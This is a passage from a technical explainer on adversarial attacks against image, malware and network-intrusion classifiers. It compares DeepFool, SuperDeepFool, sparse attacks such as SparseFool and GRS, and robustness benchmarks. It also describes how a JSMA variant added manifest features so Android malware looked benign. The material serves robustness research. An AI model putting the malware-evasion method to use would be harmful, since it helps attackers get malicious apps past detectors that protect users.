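
Even when shortened to end at the decision boundary, DeepFool's perturbations are longer than SuperDeepFool's. On a wide residual network, a larger relative of ResNet-18, this shortening reduced DeepFool's median length from 0.19 to 0.16 and SuperDeepFool's from 0.10 to 0.09. Most of DeepFool's excess length on this network therefore came from the direction of its perturbations.

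### Other ways to search for the minimum

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack minimises a weighted sum, as the method of Szegedy and colleagues does. The sum is the squared L2 size of the perturbation plus μ times the original class's lead, which counts as zero once another class is ahead. Choosing μ is difficult. In the three-class example, A leads B by 1 and the lead falls by 5 per unit of distance along the normal. With μ = 0.04, the minimum is at a distance of 0.1, halfway to the boundary. With μ at 0.08 or above, the minimum is on the boundary, but on a neural network a very large μ can make the size term have too little effect on the optimisation.

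To find a suitable μ, the attack reruns the whole optimisation for each value it tries, so it can take tens of thousands of gradient computations. ALMA, a later attack, adjusts the weight during a single run.

Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack stays closer to DeepFool. At each step it makes a linear approximation of the boundary and finds two points on it, one nearest to the current point and one nearest to the original input. It then moves to a weighted average of the two. If the current point is 0.05 from the approximate boundary and the original input is 0.5 from it, the second point gets a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9%. The attack caps this weight at 10% in its main version.

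FAB also keeps pixel values within their limits when it computes these points. In the earlier example where clipping led to 22 steps, FAB would reach the nearest valid boundary point in one step.

When the decision changes, FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original input and continues searching for smaller perturbations. It can also restart from random points near the input, and it ends with three extra evaluations to shrink the perturbation. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, but comparing every class takes more backward passes.

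The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) follows the gradient of a loss and then rescales the perturbation to a chosen size ε. It lowers ε after a success and raises it after a failure. Pintor, Roli and colleagues developed this idea further in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, which introduced the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). FMN estimates the first ε from a linear approximation, as DeepFool does. It then changes ε by a percentage that shrinks during the run, so the perturbation moves back and forth across the boundary in ever smaller steps.

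FMN shortens a perturbation only when it exceeds ε, while DDN always rescales it. Pintor and colleagues explain that constant rescaling hinders the search under norms other than L2, especially those that favour few changed pixels. FMN works for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. Both attacks compute about one gradient per iteration and typically run for 100 to 1,000 iterations.

### How the attacks compare

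Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these attacks with their own. The table gives median L2 sizes, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
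| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |

SuperDeepFool's advantage is clearer in speed than in perturbation size, where it often beats the next best attack by only 0.01. The paper also reports two DeepFool medians for an ordinary wide residual network on CIFAR-10, 0.26 in this comparison and 0.19 in the shortening experiment, without explaining the difference.

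A large disagreement between attacks is a sign that some of them have missed much smaller perturbations. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, SuperDeepFool and ALMA succeeded on every image. SuperDeepFool's median perturbation size was 1.37 after 52 gradient computations, and ALMA's was 1.26 after 1,000. DeepFool's median was 5.31 and FAB's was 3.34. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 4.63% of images. On an ordinary MNIST network, the six attacks tested, which did not include DeepFool, all had medians between 1.34 and 1.37.

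An attack's error can also distort comparisons between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 with max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small area, and one without pooling. The median perturbation DeepFool found was 0.90 with max-pooling and 0.40 without, so pooling seemed to more than double the robustness. With SuperDeepFool, the median was only about 30% larger with max-pooling, at 0.21 compared with 0.16.

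*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* compares DeepFool, DDN and a penalty attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's. For each image, Brau and colleagues used the smallest perturbation found by any of the three as the reference. Across four datasets, the average distance exceeded this reference by 22% to 30% for DeepFool, 10% to 19% for DDN and 2% to 5% for the penalty attack, which needed more than 30,000 evaluations per image. DeepFool did better here than in the comparison on larger networks, but these averages cover only images fairly close to the boundary.

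### SuperDeepFool in training and in AutoAttack

The previous section compared a network trained on SuperDeepFool images with a DDN-trained one under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5. At other budgets, the gain in accuracy was larger:

| L2 budget | Trained with DDN | Trained with SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |

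The second network's accuracy falls by 11.6 points as the budget rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but by only 4.2 points from 0.5 to 0.6. These drops are unusually uneven for tests on 1,000 images, so the exact gain at any one budget is uncertain.

After the training, SuperDeepFool's median perturbation on the network was still smaller than that of any of the other four attacks tested, so the training had not just made the network resistant to SuperDeepFool.

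Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also replaced AutoAttack's slowest component, a targeted gradient attack, with SuperDeepFool. On six defended CIFAR-10 networks, this reduced the number of gradient computations by a factor of 1.3 to 2.9. The measured robust accuracy fell by up to 4.2 points on four networks, stayed the same on one and rose by 0.8 points on another. The rise means the new version missed some perturbations that the standard one found.

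The paper states that SuperDeepFool and the component it replaced differ on only a handful of 1,000 images, which is not entirely consistent with a gap of 4.2 points, or 42 images. Running SuperDeepFool first and keeping all the original attacks is safer, and it made AutoAttack up to twice as fast because the later attacks had fewer images left to process.

### Combining several attacks

AttackBench is a benchmark that compares individual attacks by how close they come to the best known result. For each image, it keeps the smallest perturbation found by any attack in a fixed collection. It then plots robust accuracy against perturbation size and measures the area under the curve, up to the size ε_min at which the combined attacks fool the classifier on every image. A smaller area means a stronger attack. Scionis and colleagues give its optimality index as:

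index = (a × ε_min − area for one attack) ÷ (a × ε_min − area for all attacks combined)

Here a is the accuracy on unaltered images. With a = 0.9 and ε_min = 2, an attack with an area of 0.9 and a combined area of 0.8 has an index of 0.9 ÷ 1, or 90%. An index of 100% means only that no other attack in the collection did better, so the true minimum may still be smaller.

Scionis and colleagues used this index to build combinations of attacks with a total budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. They chose the combinations using 17 defended classifiers and tested them on 13 others. Under L2, the average index rose from 98.8% with 4,000 queries to 99.6% with 12,000.

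At AutoAttack's standard L2 budgets, the combinations matched or beat it on all 13 classifiers. With 12,000 queries, they gave a robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was on an ImageNet classifier, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the combination left 15.5%. Under L1, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 classifiers and was better by 0.6 points on average. But AutoAttack often needed fewer queries, because it stops attacking an image once it succeeds.

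The L2 combination with the largest budget used 8,700 of its 12,000 queries for random restarts and for runs aimed at particular wrong classes. It used none for DDN or FMN, which may be strong attacks on their own but added too little to the ones already chosen.

The study is only partly independent of FMN, since Pintor, Roli and Biggio worked on both. The collection also leaves out DeepFool and SuperDeepFool, so the study can't be used to confirm SuperDeepFool's advantage.

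To save computation, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve, but they could also lower the established one's. Both curves are upper bounds, so proving that the established defence is more robust would require a lower bound for it.

### Lower bounds

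The length of the gradient gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. Suppose the original class leads by g, and the gradient of that lead has length at most G within a distance R of the input. Then no perturbation smaller than both R and g ÷ G can change the decision.

For f = x1x2 − 1, the lead at (2, 1) is 1, and the gradient's length at any point equals that point's distance from the origin. The gradient's length within R of the input is therefore at most √5 + R. Solving R = 1 ÷ (√5 + R) gives R = 0.382, so the true distance is at least 0.382. It is at most 0.4837, the length of the perturbation SuperDeepFool found.

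The longest gradient in a region is hard to find for a large network. CLEVER estimates a lower bound by sampling gradients at random points nearby, but it can miss the longest one, so the bound is not proven. Verification methods such as β-CROWN instead calculate bounds on the values inside the network. Brau and colleagues note that β-CROWN handles only ReLU networks and is better suited to L-infinity. Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks, but it proves the robustness of a new classifier that combines many noisy evaluations of the original.

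Brau and colleagues take a different approach. Their method computes the gradient of the lead once, then follows a straight line in that direction until it reaches the boundary, at a distance t. It repeats this for each rival class and keeps the shortest distance. Since t is the size of a perturbation that reaches the boundary, the true distance d cannot be larger. Close enough to the boundary, d also cannot be much smaller:

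t ÷ ρ < d ≤ t, for a chosen ρ between √2 and 2

The proof limits two sources of error. The gradient at the input must be within an angle α of the normal at the nearest boundary point. Near that point, the boundary must stay between two parallel planes, each d × cos 2α from the point. The straight line then crosses the farther plane within a distance of (1 + cos 2α) × d ÷ cos α, which equals 2 cos α × d, so ρ is 2 cos α.

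The inequality holds for inputs within a distance σ of the boundary, where σ depends on ρ. For ρ ≈ 1.461, Brau and colleagues show that σ is at least about 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the fastest rate at which the gradient changes there. An input outside this zone is at least σ from the boundary, so the smaller of σ and t ÷ ρ is a lower bound on d for every input.

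In the example, t is 0.490 and t ÷ ρ is 0.336, which is below the true distance of 0.483. But the formula for σ gives at most 0.19, so the lower bound it could prove is weaker than the 0.382 from the gradient's length.

Computing σ for a real network requires knowing the smallest gradient and the gradient's fastest change over a whole region. Brau and colleagues could not compute these, so they estimated σ from test images. With ρ ≈ 1.461, the estimates were 0.59 for MNIST and 0.13 for CIFAR-10. They then attacked images within the estimated zones using perturbations no larger than t ÷ ρ. One attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 and one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The inequality is a theorem, but a bound that uses an estimated σ is not guaranteed to hold.

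### Checklist for a reported distance

1. Increase the number of steps and see whether the distance falls. On the robust MNIST network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues raised FMN's limit from 100 to 1,000 iterations, and its success rate rose from 67.8% to 89%. ALMA's median fell to a quarter of its earlier value.
2. Restart the attack from several random points near the input and aim some runs at particular wrong classes. Keep the smallest perturbation for each image.
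3. Measure the perturbation only after clipping and rounding the final image and confirming that the decision is still changed.
4. Report failures next to the distance and say how the average or median treats them. If an attack succeeds on 89% of images and the failures count as larger distances, the median over all images is the 56th percentile of the successes.
5. Run a second attack that searches differently, such as FMN after SuperDeepFool. If the results disagree widely on many images, the search needs more work.
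6. Apply the shrinking test to every perturbation. Ten halvings of the interval between the original input and the perturbed one locate a boundary crossing to within 0.1% of the perturbation's length, using only forward passes. Then measure the angle there, allowing for pixels at their limits.

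## Crossing the boundary by changing few pixels

Gradients are much more useful for finding a short perturbation than for finding one that changes as few pixels as possible. The L0 size of a perturbation rises by 1 as soon as a pixel changes at all, then stays the same however much the pixel changes, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attacker has to choose a set of pixels, and the best values must be found separately for each set. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible sets of 50 pixels.

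The usual workaround is to minimise L1 instead. L1 grows steadily as each change gets larger, and minimising it tends to leave most features unchanged, as the L1 version of DeepFool did in the three-class example.

Limits on pixel values can make a sparse perturbation fail. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) reports that the L1 version of DeepFool fooled VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet, on almost every image while changing only 0.037% of the pixels on average. But clipping the images to the valid range reduced the success rate to 13%. Clipping affects an L2 perturbation less, since it spreads small changes over almost every pixel.

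Clipping at every step didn't help either, and the three-class example shows a likely reason. At (0.1, 0.98, 0.5), class A leads B by 0.28 and the boundary normal is (3, 4, 0). The L1 step raises x2, the most influential feature, by 0.07 to 1.05. Clipping returns it to 1, where A still leads by 0.20. The next step picks x2 again, but x2 is already at its maximum, so the attack makes no further progress.

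### SparseFool, step by step

SparseFool, the attack that Modas and colleagues propose, sets a feature aside once it has used it. It relies on DeepFool to find the boundary:

1. Run the L2 version of DeepFool from the current image to find a point x_B just across the boundary.
2. Compute the boundary normal w at x_B, as SuperDeepFool does.
3. Replace the boundary with a hyperplane, a flat surface, that passes through x_B at a right angle to w.
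4. Take the unused feature with the largest |wⱼ| and move it just far enough to reach the hyperplane, or to its limit if that comes first.
5. Repeat step 4 with the next feature until the image reaches the hyperplane.
6. If the classifier still outputs the original class, return to step 1 from the new image, with all features available again.

One round would be enough if the boundary were flat. But real boundaries are flat only locally, so a large change to a few pixels can move the image to where the hyperplane is no longer a good approximation.

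In the example, SparseFool raises x2 to 1, then closes the remaining gap of 0.20 by raising x1 by 0.067. The perturbation (0.067, 0.02, 0) has the smallest possible L1 size, 0.087. However, raising x1 alone by 0.093 would also reach the boundary, so SparseFool changes one more feature than necessary. This happens because it ranks features by influence alone, without accounting for how far each can still move. For a flat boundary, ranking features by influence times remaining room minimizes the number of features changed. Here that product is 2.7 for x1 and 0.08 for x2.

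The inner loop of the published pseudocode runs until the distance to the hyperplane is exactly zero. Rounding errors can prevent this, so an implementation should accept a small tolerance. Otherwise the attack may make tiny, pointless changes to further features. The loop also needs to exit when every useful feature has reached its limit.

That case can arise when SparseFool's one control parameter, λ, moves the hyperplane further away. If x is the current image, the hyperplane passes through x + λ(x_B − x), with λ at least 1. On 4,000 ImageNet images, higher values of λ fooled the network more often and in fewer rounds, but changed more pixels. The same trade-off appears in the three-class example at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where A leads B by 1. With λ = 1, SparseFool raises x2 by 0.25 and stops. With λ = 3, it has to close a gap of 3. Raising x2 to its limit closes only 2 of that, so SparseFool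 also raises x1 by 0.33.

### Pixels or colour channels

The choice between counting colour pixels and counting their channel values affects the attack itself as well as the reported figure. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, present an attack called ATOS that can minimise either. Their averages for untargeted attacks show how much the choice matters:

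| Network | ATOS minimises | Pixels changed | Channel values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | channel values | 10 | 14 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | pixels | 6 | 18 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | channel values | 131 | 141 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | pixels | 98 | 256 |

Each version wins by its own count and loses by the other.

Modas and colleagues report SparseFool's results as percentages of pixels, but the attack changes individual channel values, so it is unclear which of the two the percentages count. In a 224 × 224 colour image, 0.21% would be about 105 pixels or 316 channel values. The two counts are the same for greyscale images such as MNIST digits, which have one channel value per pixel.

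### SparseFool's results

On MNIST, SparseFool changed a median of 1.66% of the pixels (about 13), compared with 4.85% (about 38) for JSMA. It took 0.14 seconds per image, compared with JSMA's 0.66, and fooled the network on 99.9% of images, compared with 95.7%. On two CIFAR-10 networks, SparseFool changed between a third and half as many pixels as JSMA and was 13 to 18 times faster.

The comparison puts JSMA at a disadvantage. Modas and colleagues gave it a random target class for each image and stopped it as soon as the classifier output any wrong class. JSMA therefore changed pixels to move the image toward a class that might be far away, while SparseFool moved it toward a nearby one. In Wiyatno and Xu's experiments, the version of JSMA that chooses its own direction changed an average of 14.1 pixels on MNIST. They used a different network and reported an average rather than a median,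 but the figure is close enough to SparseFool's median of 13 to suggest that much of SparseFool's advantage in sparsity came from the choice of target.

JSMA's pair search makes it impractical on ImageNet, so Modas and colleagues tested SparseFool there without comparing it to JSMA. SparseFool fooled all four networks on every image, changing 0.21% of the pixels and taking about 7 seconds per image. As a control, they set a similar number of randomly chosen channel values to 0 or 255, which fooled the same networks on only 10% to 18% of images.

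SparseFool can still change many more pixels than necessary. The one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that tries one pixel, then two, and so on, needed to change only 0.15% to 0.2% of the pixels on the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 1.07% to 1.27% for SparseFool. It took 103 to 167 seconds per image, and Modas and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. On MNIST, the one-pixel attack needed more pixels than SparseFool, at 9.43%.

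The changed pixels don't have to stand out. In a test on 100 ImageNet images, Modas and colleagues limited each change to ±25 on the 0–255 scale, and SparseFool needed hardly more pixels than with the full range. In pictures of animals, the changes often clustered around the head. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, sees this as a sign that adversarial examples are connected to the features classifiers learn, but describes the correlation as qualitative.

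### Searching within a fixed number of pixels

SparseFool is a minimum-norm attack, meaning it tries to change the classifier's decision by altering as few pixels as possible. Most later work on robust classifiers instead sets a limit of k pixels, lets the attack change each one to any valid colour, and counts how many images the classifier still gets right.

GreedyFool, from 2020, most closely resembles JSMA. Song and Jung's *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says that it uses gradients to select influential pixels greedily, then prunes redundant changes. The pruning addresses a weakness of JSMA, which cannot undo a change. Heshmati and colleagues write that GreedyFool also uses a distortion map to favour places where a change is harder to see.

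Sparse-PGD gives each pixel a continuous score instead of making a yes-or-no choice, and the scores form a mask that determines which pixels change. The attack follows gradients to adjust the scores and the new pixel colours in turn. If it stops improving, it draws a new mask. Its two versions treat the gradient differently, but both keep the result of every step, whether or not it helped.

Sparse-RS uses no gradients. It starts with k random pixels, swaps some of them for other random pixels, and sets each channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1 at random. It keeps the swap only if the loss improves. The number of pixels per swap shrinks during the search.

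The current standard, sparse-AutoAttack, runs Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD, and counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows why it needs all three. When the attacks could change 50 pixels of each ImageNet image, the robust transformer XCiT still classified 30.5% of images correctly under Sparse-PGD and 40.3% under Sparse-RS. When they could change 20 pixels of each CIFAR-10 image, a network trained on sparse perturbations still classified at least 80.5% correctly under Sparse-PGD but only 61.4% under Sparse-RS.

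A simplified calculation in the same paper shows how a random search can do so much better. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and that the attacker may change 20 pixels and needs ten of the helpful ones. If the gradient carries no information, a gradient-based attack that keeps every step finds a successful set about once in 70 million tries. A random search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps, because it keeps each helpful pixel it finds.

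Gradients help an attack choose pixels when they accurately predict the effect of a full pixel change. On some robust ImageNet networks, they are least accurate for the pixels they rank highest, where the classifier is also least linear. For two of these networks, the gradients predicted that adding one of the top 0.1% of pixels would cut the correct class's lead by 0.07 to 0.08, but on average the lead rose by 0.02 to 0.05.

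The best predictor of which attack would win on CIFAR-10 was how closely the derivatives' ranking of pixels already in the set matched a ranking by the actual effect of removing them. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.36 on the five networks where Sparse-PGD won, and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won. An evaluator could measure this correlation on a few images, but the exact threshold is uncertain because the comparison covered only 12 networks.

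Sparse perturbations also depend heavily on the network they were computed on. Song and Jung attacked a ResNet-50 with SparseFool, GreedyFool, Sparse-PGD and PGD₀, an older attack that takes gradient steps and then keeps only the largest changes. They allowed changes to 10% to 13% of the pixels and limited each change to 10 levels out of 255. All four attacks fooled the ResNet-50 on nearly every image, but the altered images fooled five other convolutional networks at most 20.3% of the time on average, and five transformers at most 6.9%. These attacks are therefore likely to work poorly for an attacker who can only train a substitute network and transfer the results.

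### Gradients propose and the loss decides

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two kinds of search in an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Its score to beat is the correct class's lead, meaning its logit minus the highest other logit:

1. Choose k pixels at random, give them random values, and compute the lead and its gradient.
2. Score each unchanged pixel by how far the lead should fall if each of its channels went to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of the gradient favours.
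3. Score each changed pixel by how much its change seems to be lowering the lead.
4. Draw q unchanged pixels, favouring high scores, and q changed pixels, favouring low scores. Change the first group and restore the second.
5. Run the classifier on the new image. If the lead fell, keep the swap. If not, undo it and leave those pixels out of the draw until another swap succeeds.

The search stops when another class takes the lead, or after 10,000 steps. The number q starts at 80% of k and shrinks on a fixed schedule. While the lead is large, the attack uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, instead of the lead's gradient.

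A temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring pixels. The probability of drawing a pixel is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. A pixel with z = 4 is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at T = 4, and 55 times as likely at T = 1. GRS adds pixels at T = 4 and removes them at T = 1, because the derivatives are usually better at ranking removals than additions. When GRS also added pixels at T = 1, two ImageNet networks still classified 13.0% and 11.0% of images correctly, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% when it added them at T = 4.

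The tests covered 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. The budget was 5 or 10 pixels on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 20 on the robust ones, and 20, 50 or 100 on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly for some of these networks. GreedyPixel, another attack, changes pixels one at a time in order of their saliency in the original image.

| Network and training | Pixels | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | GreedyPixel |
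|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 adversarial (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse adversarial (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity adversarial (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 58.6 |

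Over 18 main combinations of network and budget, GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack on eight, level on nine and weaker on one, which used the L2-trained network in the table. GRS also takes less computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, it uses 3 units per image for every 10,000 steps, while sparse-AutoAttack uses up to 7. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than sparse-AutoAttack's three attacks run in full. The speedup will often be smaller in practice, because sparse-AutoAttack skips its later attacks on an image once an earlier one has succeeded.

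GRS fails on some images where sparse-AutoAttack succeeds. Running both attacks on XCiT lowered its accuracy under attack to 23.4%, three percentage points lower than with GRS alone, so combining them is worthwhile when computing time allows.

### Where saliency ranking stands

The comparison doesn't include JSMA. GreedyPixel, the most similar attack tested, did far worse than GRS: on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, it left 48% to 69% of images correctly classified, while GRS left 3% to 12%. JSMA would probably do better than GreedyPixel because it recomputes its ranking after every change. But as described earlier, it would still keep every change, including those that hurt the attack.

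Other experiments measured how much the ranking contributes. On five CIFAR-10 combinations, an earlier version of GRS lost 0.5 to 1.3 points when it chose pixels uniformly at random instead of by their scores, and 0.9 to 2.5 points when it gave new pixels random values instead of following the gradient's sign. The sign, which gives the direction to move a pixel, is more dependable than the ranking used to choose the pixel.

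The ranking seems to be most useful early in a search. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, gradient-guided proposals succeeded 1.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's at around step 100, but no more often at around step 1,000. By then, the only images left were those on which the attack had so far failed. The early advantage fits JSMA's good results on ordinary networks, where a few dozen changes are often enough.

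For a robust image classifier, a JSMA result alone is weak evidence of robustness, and GRS or sparse-AutoAttack is a better test. Saliency is still useful for proposing changes if the attacker checks each one. One result remains unexplained. On the sTRADES network, the derivatives ranked pixels worse than chance, yet GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, and removing the gradient-based choices weakened GRS.

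### Changing pixels in groups

An attack that minimises the number of pixels usually scatters its changes. ATOS can gather them into regions by penalising groups of pixels. It slides a window over the image, treats each position as a group, and adds a penalty for each group:

1 − e^(−s ÷ 2σ²)

Here s is the sum of the squared changes in the window. When σ is large, the total penalty behaves like the squared L2 size. As σ shrinks, the penalty approaches 1 for any window that contains a change and stays at 0 for the others, so the total approaches the number of affected windows. ATOS starts with a large σ and halves it repeatedly in most of its experiments, so the optimisation starts with an easy problem.

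Overlapping windows favour changes to neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, ATOS uses 4 × 4 windows and moves them one pixel at a time, so a pixel away from the edges belongs to 16 windows. Two distant pixels affect 32 windows, while two pixels side by side share 12 and affect only 20.

Attacks that group their changes alter more pixels. On ResNet-152, the untargeted group version of ATOS changed an average of 666 pixels, compared with 98 for the version that minimised the number of changed pixels. GSE, an earlier group attack, changed 558 pixels but spread them over more windows, and it failed on 1.6% of images. GSE changed fewer pixels than ATOS in three of the six comparisons by Heshmati and colleagues, although they state that ATOS usually changes fewer than its rivals. ATOS does better on success rate and on keeping the changes together.

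Heshmati and colleagues also use JSMA's adversarial saliency map to score explanations. They mark the pixels whose saliency exceeds a threshold, then compute what share of the perturbation's L2 norm falls on them. ATOS scored higher than StrAttack, an older group attack. Saliency can poorly predict the effect of a full pixel change, so a high score is stronger evidence that the perturbation agrees with the gradients than that the marked regions decide the class.

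### How adversarial training changes sparse attacks

Modas and colleagues found that adversarial training under L-infinity gave a CIFAR-10 network little protection against SparseFool. The median share of pixels that SparseFool changed rose from 1.27% to 2.44%. They call this increase slight, although the share nearly doubled.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) report a much larger effect in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked nine network designs on four image datasets under Lp norms with p between 1 and 2, choosing each perturbation budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its original level. They then repeated the attacks after adversarial training with a random p from the same range. For p near 1, the successful attacks on the retrained networks changed a much larger part of the image, sometimes almost all of it.

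Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training forces an attacker to change more of the input. However, their attacks limit the total amount of change, and nothing in them discourages small changes to extra pixels. Their procedure also allows a larger budget against a more robust network, which leaves more change to spread across pixels. The paper contradicts itself on which of its two attacks near p = 1 is sparser, so the exact percentages also need caution.

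When limited to five pixels, the earlier version of GRS left 5.8% of images correctly classified on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 45.2% on a network adversarially trained under L-infinity, 59.6% on one trained under L2, and 71.2% on one trained on sparse perturbations. Adversarial training therefore protects against very sparse attacks, even when the training perturbations were dense. But with 20 pixels, 2% of the image, GRS left only 4.6% on the same L-infinity network and 6.4% on the L2 network, compared with 34.8% on the network trained on sparse perturbations.

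## Attacking malware, network and tabular classifiers

An attacker can set almost any pixel of an image to almost any valid value and still have an image. Many classifiers instead work on records, such as the permissions an Android app requests, the statistics of a network connection or the answers on a loan application. The attacker may have no control over some features. Changing any of the others takes work on the real program or connection, and can force further changes elsewhere. Changing few features therefore matters even when nobody looks at the input. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) summarises a study by Rigaki in which the fast gradient sign method altered every traffic feature, while JSMA altered 6% on average.

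### A record whose fields must agree

A record of a network connection includes a transport protocol and a service, and changing one can require changing the other. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two file-transfer services, TFTP, which runs on UDP, and FTP, which runs on TCP.

Classifiers often give each category its own column, with 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. Suppose a linear detector puts "benign" 0.7 behind "malicious" for a TFTP record, and the gradient of benign's lead over the columns UDP, TCP, TFTP and FTP is (1, −1, −1, 2). Three ways of changing the record give these results:

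| Column | Original | DeepFool step | Service changed | Service and protocol changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDP | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| TCP | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| TFTP | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| FTP | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Benign's lead | −0.7 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

DeepFool's step reaches the decision boundary, but no real connection has the feature values it produces, and rounding them restores the original record. Changing only the service produces FTP over UDP, which is also impossible. Changing the protocol as well cancels most of the gain, but benign still has the highest score. The combined change has an L2 norm of 2, compared with 0.26 for DeepFool's step.

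*A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) gives four criteria for a valid record: values must stay in range, binary columns must hold 0 or 1, the record must not belong to more than one mutually exclusive category, and related fields must agree. DeepFool's record breaks the first three, and FTP over UDP breaks the fourth.

### Adding features to Android malware

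Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted JSMA to binary features in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). They used DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious Android apps. DREBIN describes each app with 545,333 zeros and ones, each of which records whether the app has a particular property, such as a permission or a network address.

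The classifier outputs two probabilities, benign and malicious. Because they sum to 1, the saliency score depends on a single derivative, as in the softmax version of JSMA. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the derivative of the benign probability with respect to each feature.
2. Among the permitted features that the app lacks, choose the one with the largest derivative. If it isn't positive, stop and report failure.
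3. Set that feature to 1.
4. Stop if the classifier outputs "benign" or the attack has added 20 features. Otherwise return to step 1.

The attack never removes a feature, because doing so could break the program. It adds only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, which leaves about 234,000 to choose from. The cap of 20 added features keeps the total plausible, because an average malicious app has 62 features and a total of 82 is still within the middle half of malicious apps. Every change has size 1, so the L0 and L1 sizes are equal.

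Derivatives can be misleading for changes this large, as they can when an attack on an image moves a pixel across its full range, but a binary feature can't be changed in smaller steps.

Across 35 networks, the attack made 35% to 84% of the malware that each network had previously detected look benign. Three networks in the preprint's results table have rates below 50%, which the text gives as the lowest. On the main design, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, the rate was 63% to 69% for the three training mixtures used in later tests, and the attack added 13 to 15 features on average.

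The version published in 2017 reports the attack only on this main design, so its highest rate is 69% instead of 84%. It also states more explicitly that each chosen feature must correspond to a single added line, and notes that one line can switch on several features at once.

Across all the malware, the attack used only 89 different features, about 0.04% of those in the manifest (the published version incorrectly gives 0.0004%). Against one network, it added the same permission to 87% of the samples. The classifiers apparently treated a few easily declared properties as strong evidence that an app was harmless.

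In a test of defences, Grosse and colleagues trained networks only on manifest features, all of which the attacker could add. The evasion rate rose to as much as 99%, so the features the attacker could not change had evidently made the detector harder to evade.

Defensive distillation at temperature 10 reduced the rate to 38.5% on one network in the published version. The attack used softmax derivatives, which distillation can make useless, so some of the improvement may be gradient masking. Retraining one network with 100 extra samples of altered malware lowered its evasion rate from 73% to 67%, but using 250 raised it to 79%. The 73% starting rate conflicts with the maximum of 69% reported elsewhere in the same publication.

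These results are for feature vectors. The claim that the altered apps would still work depends on the restrictions, and the evasion rates don't measure whether a rebuilt app runs and works as before.

### Repairing network records during the search

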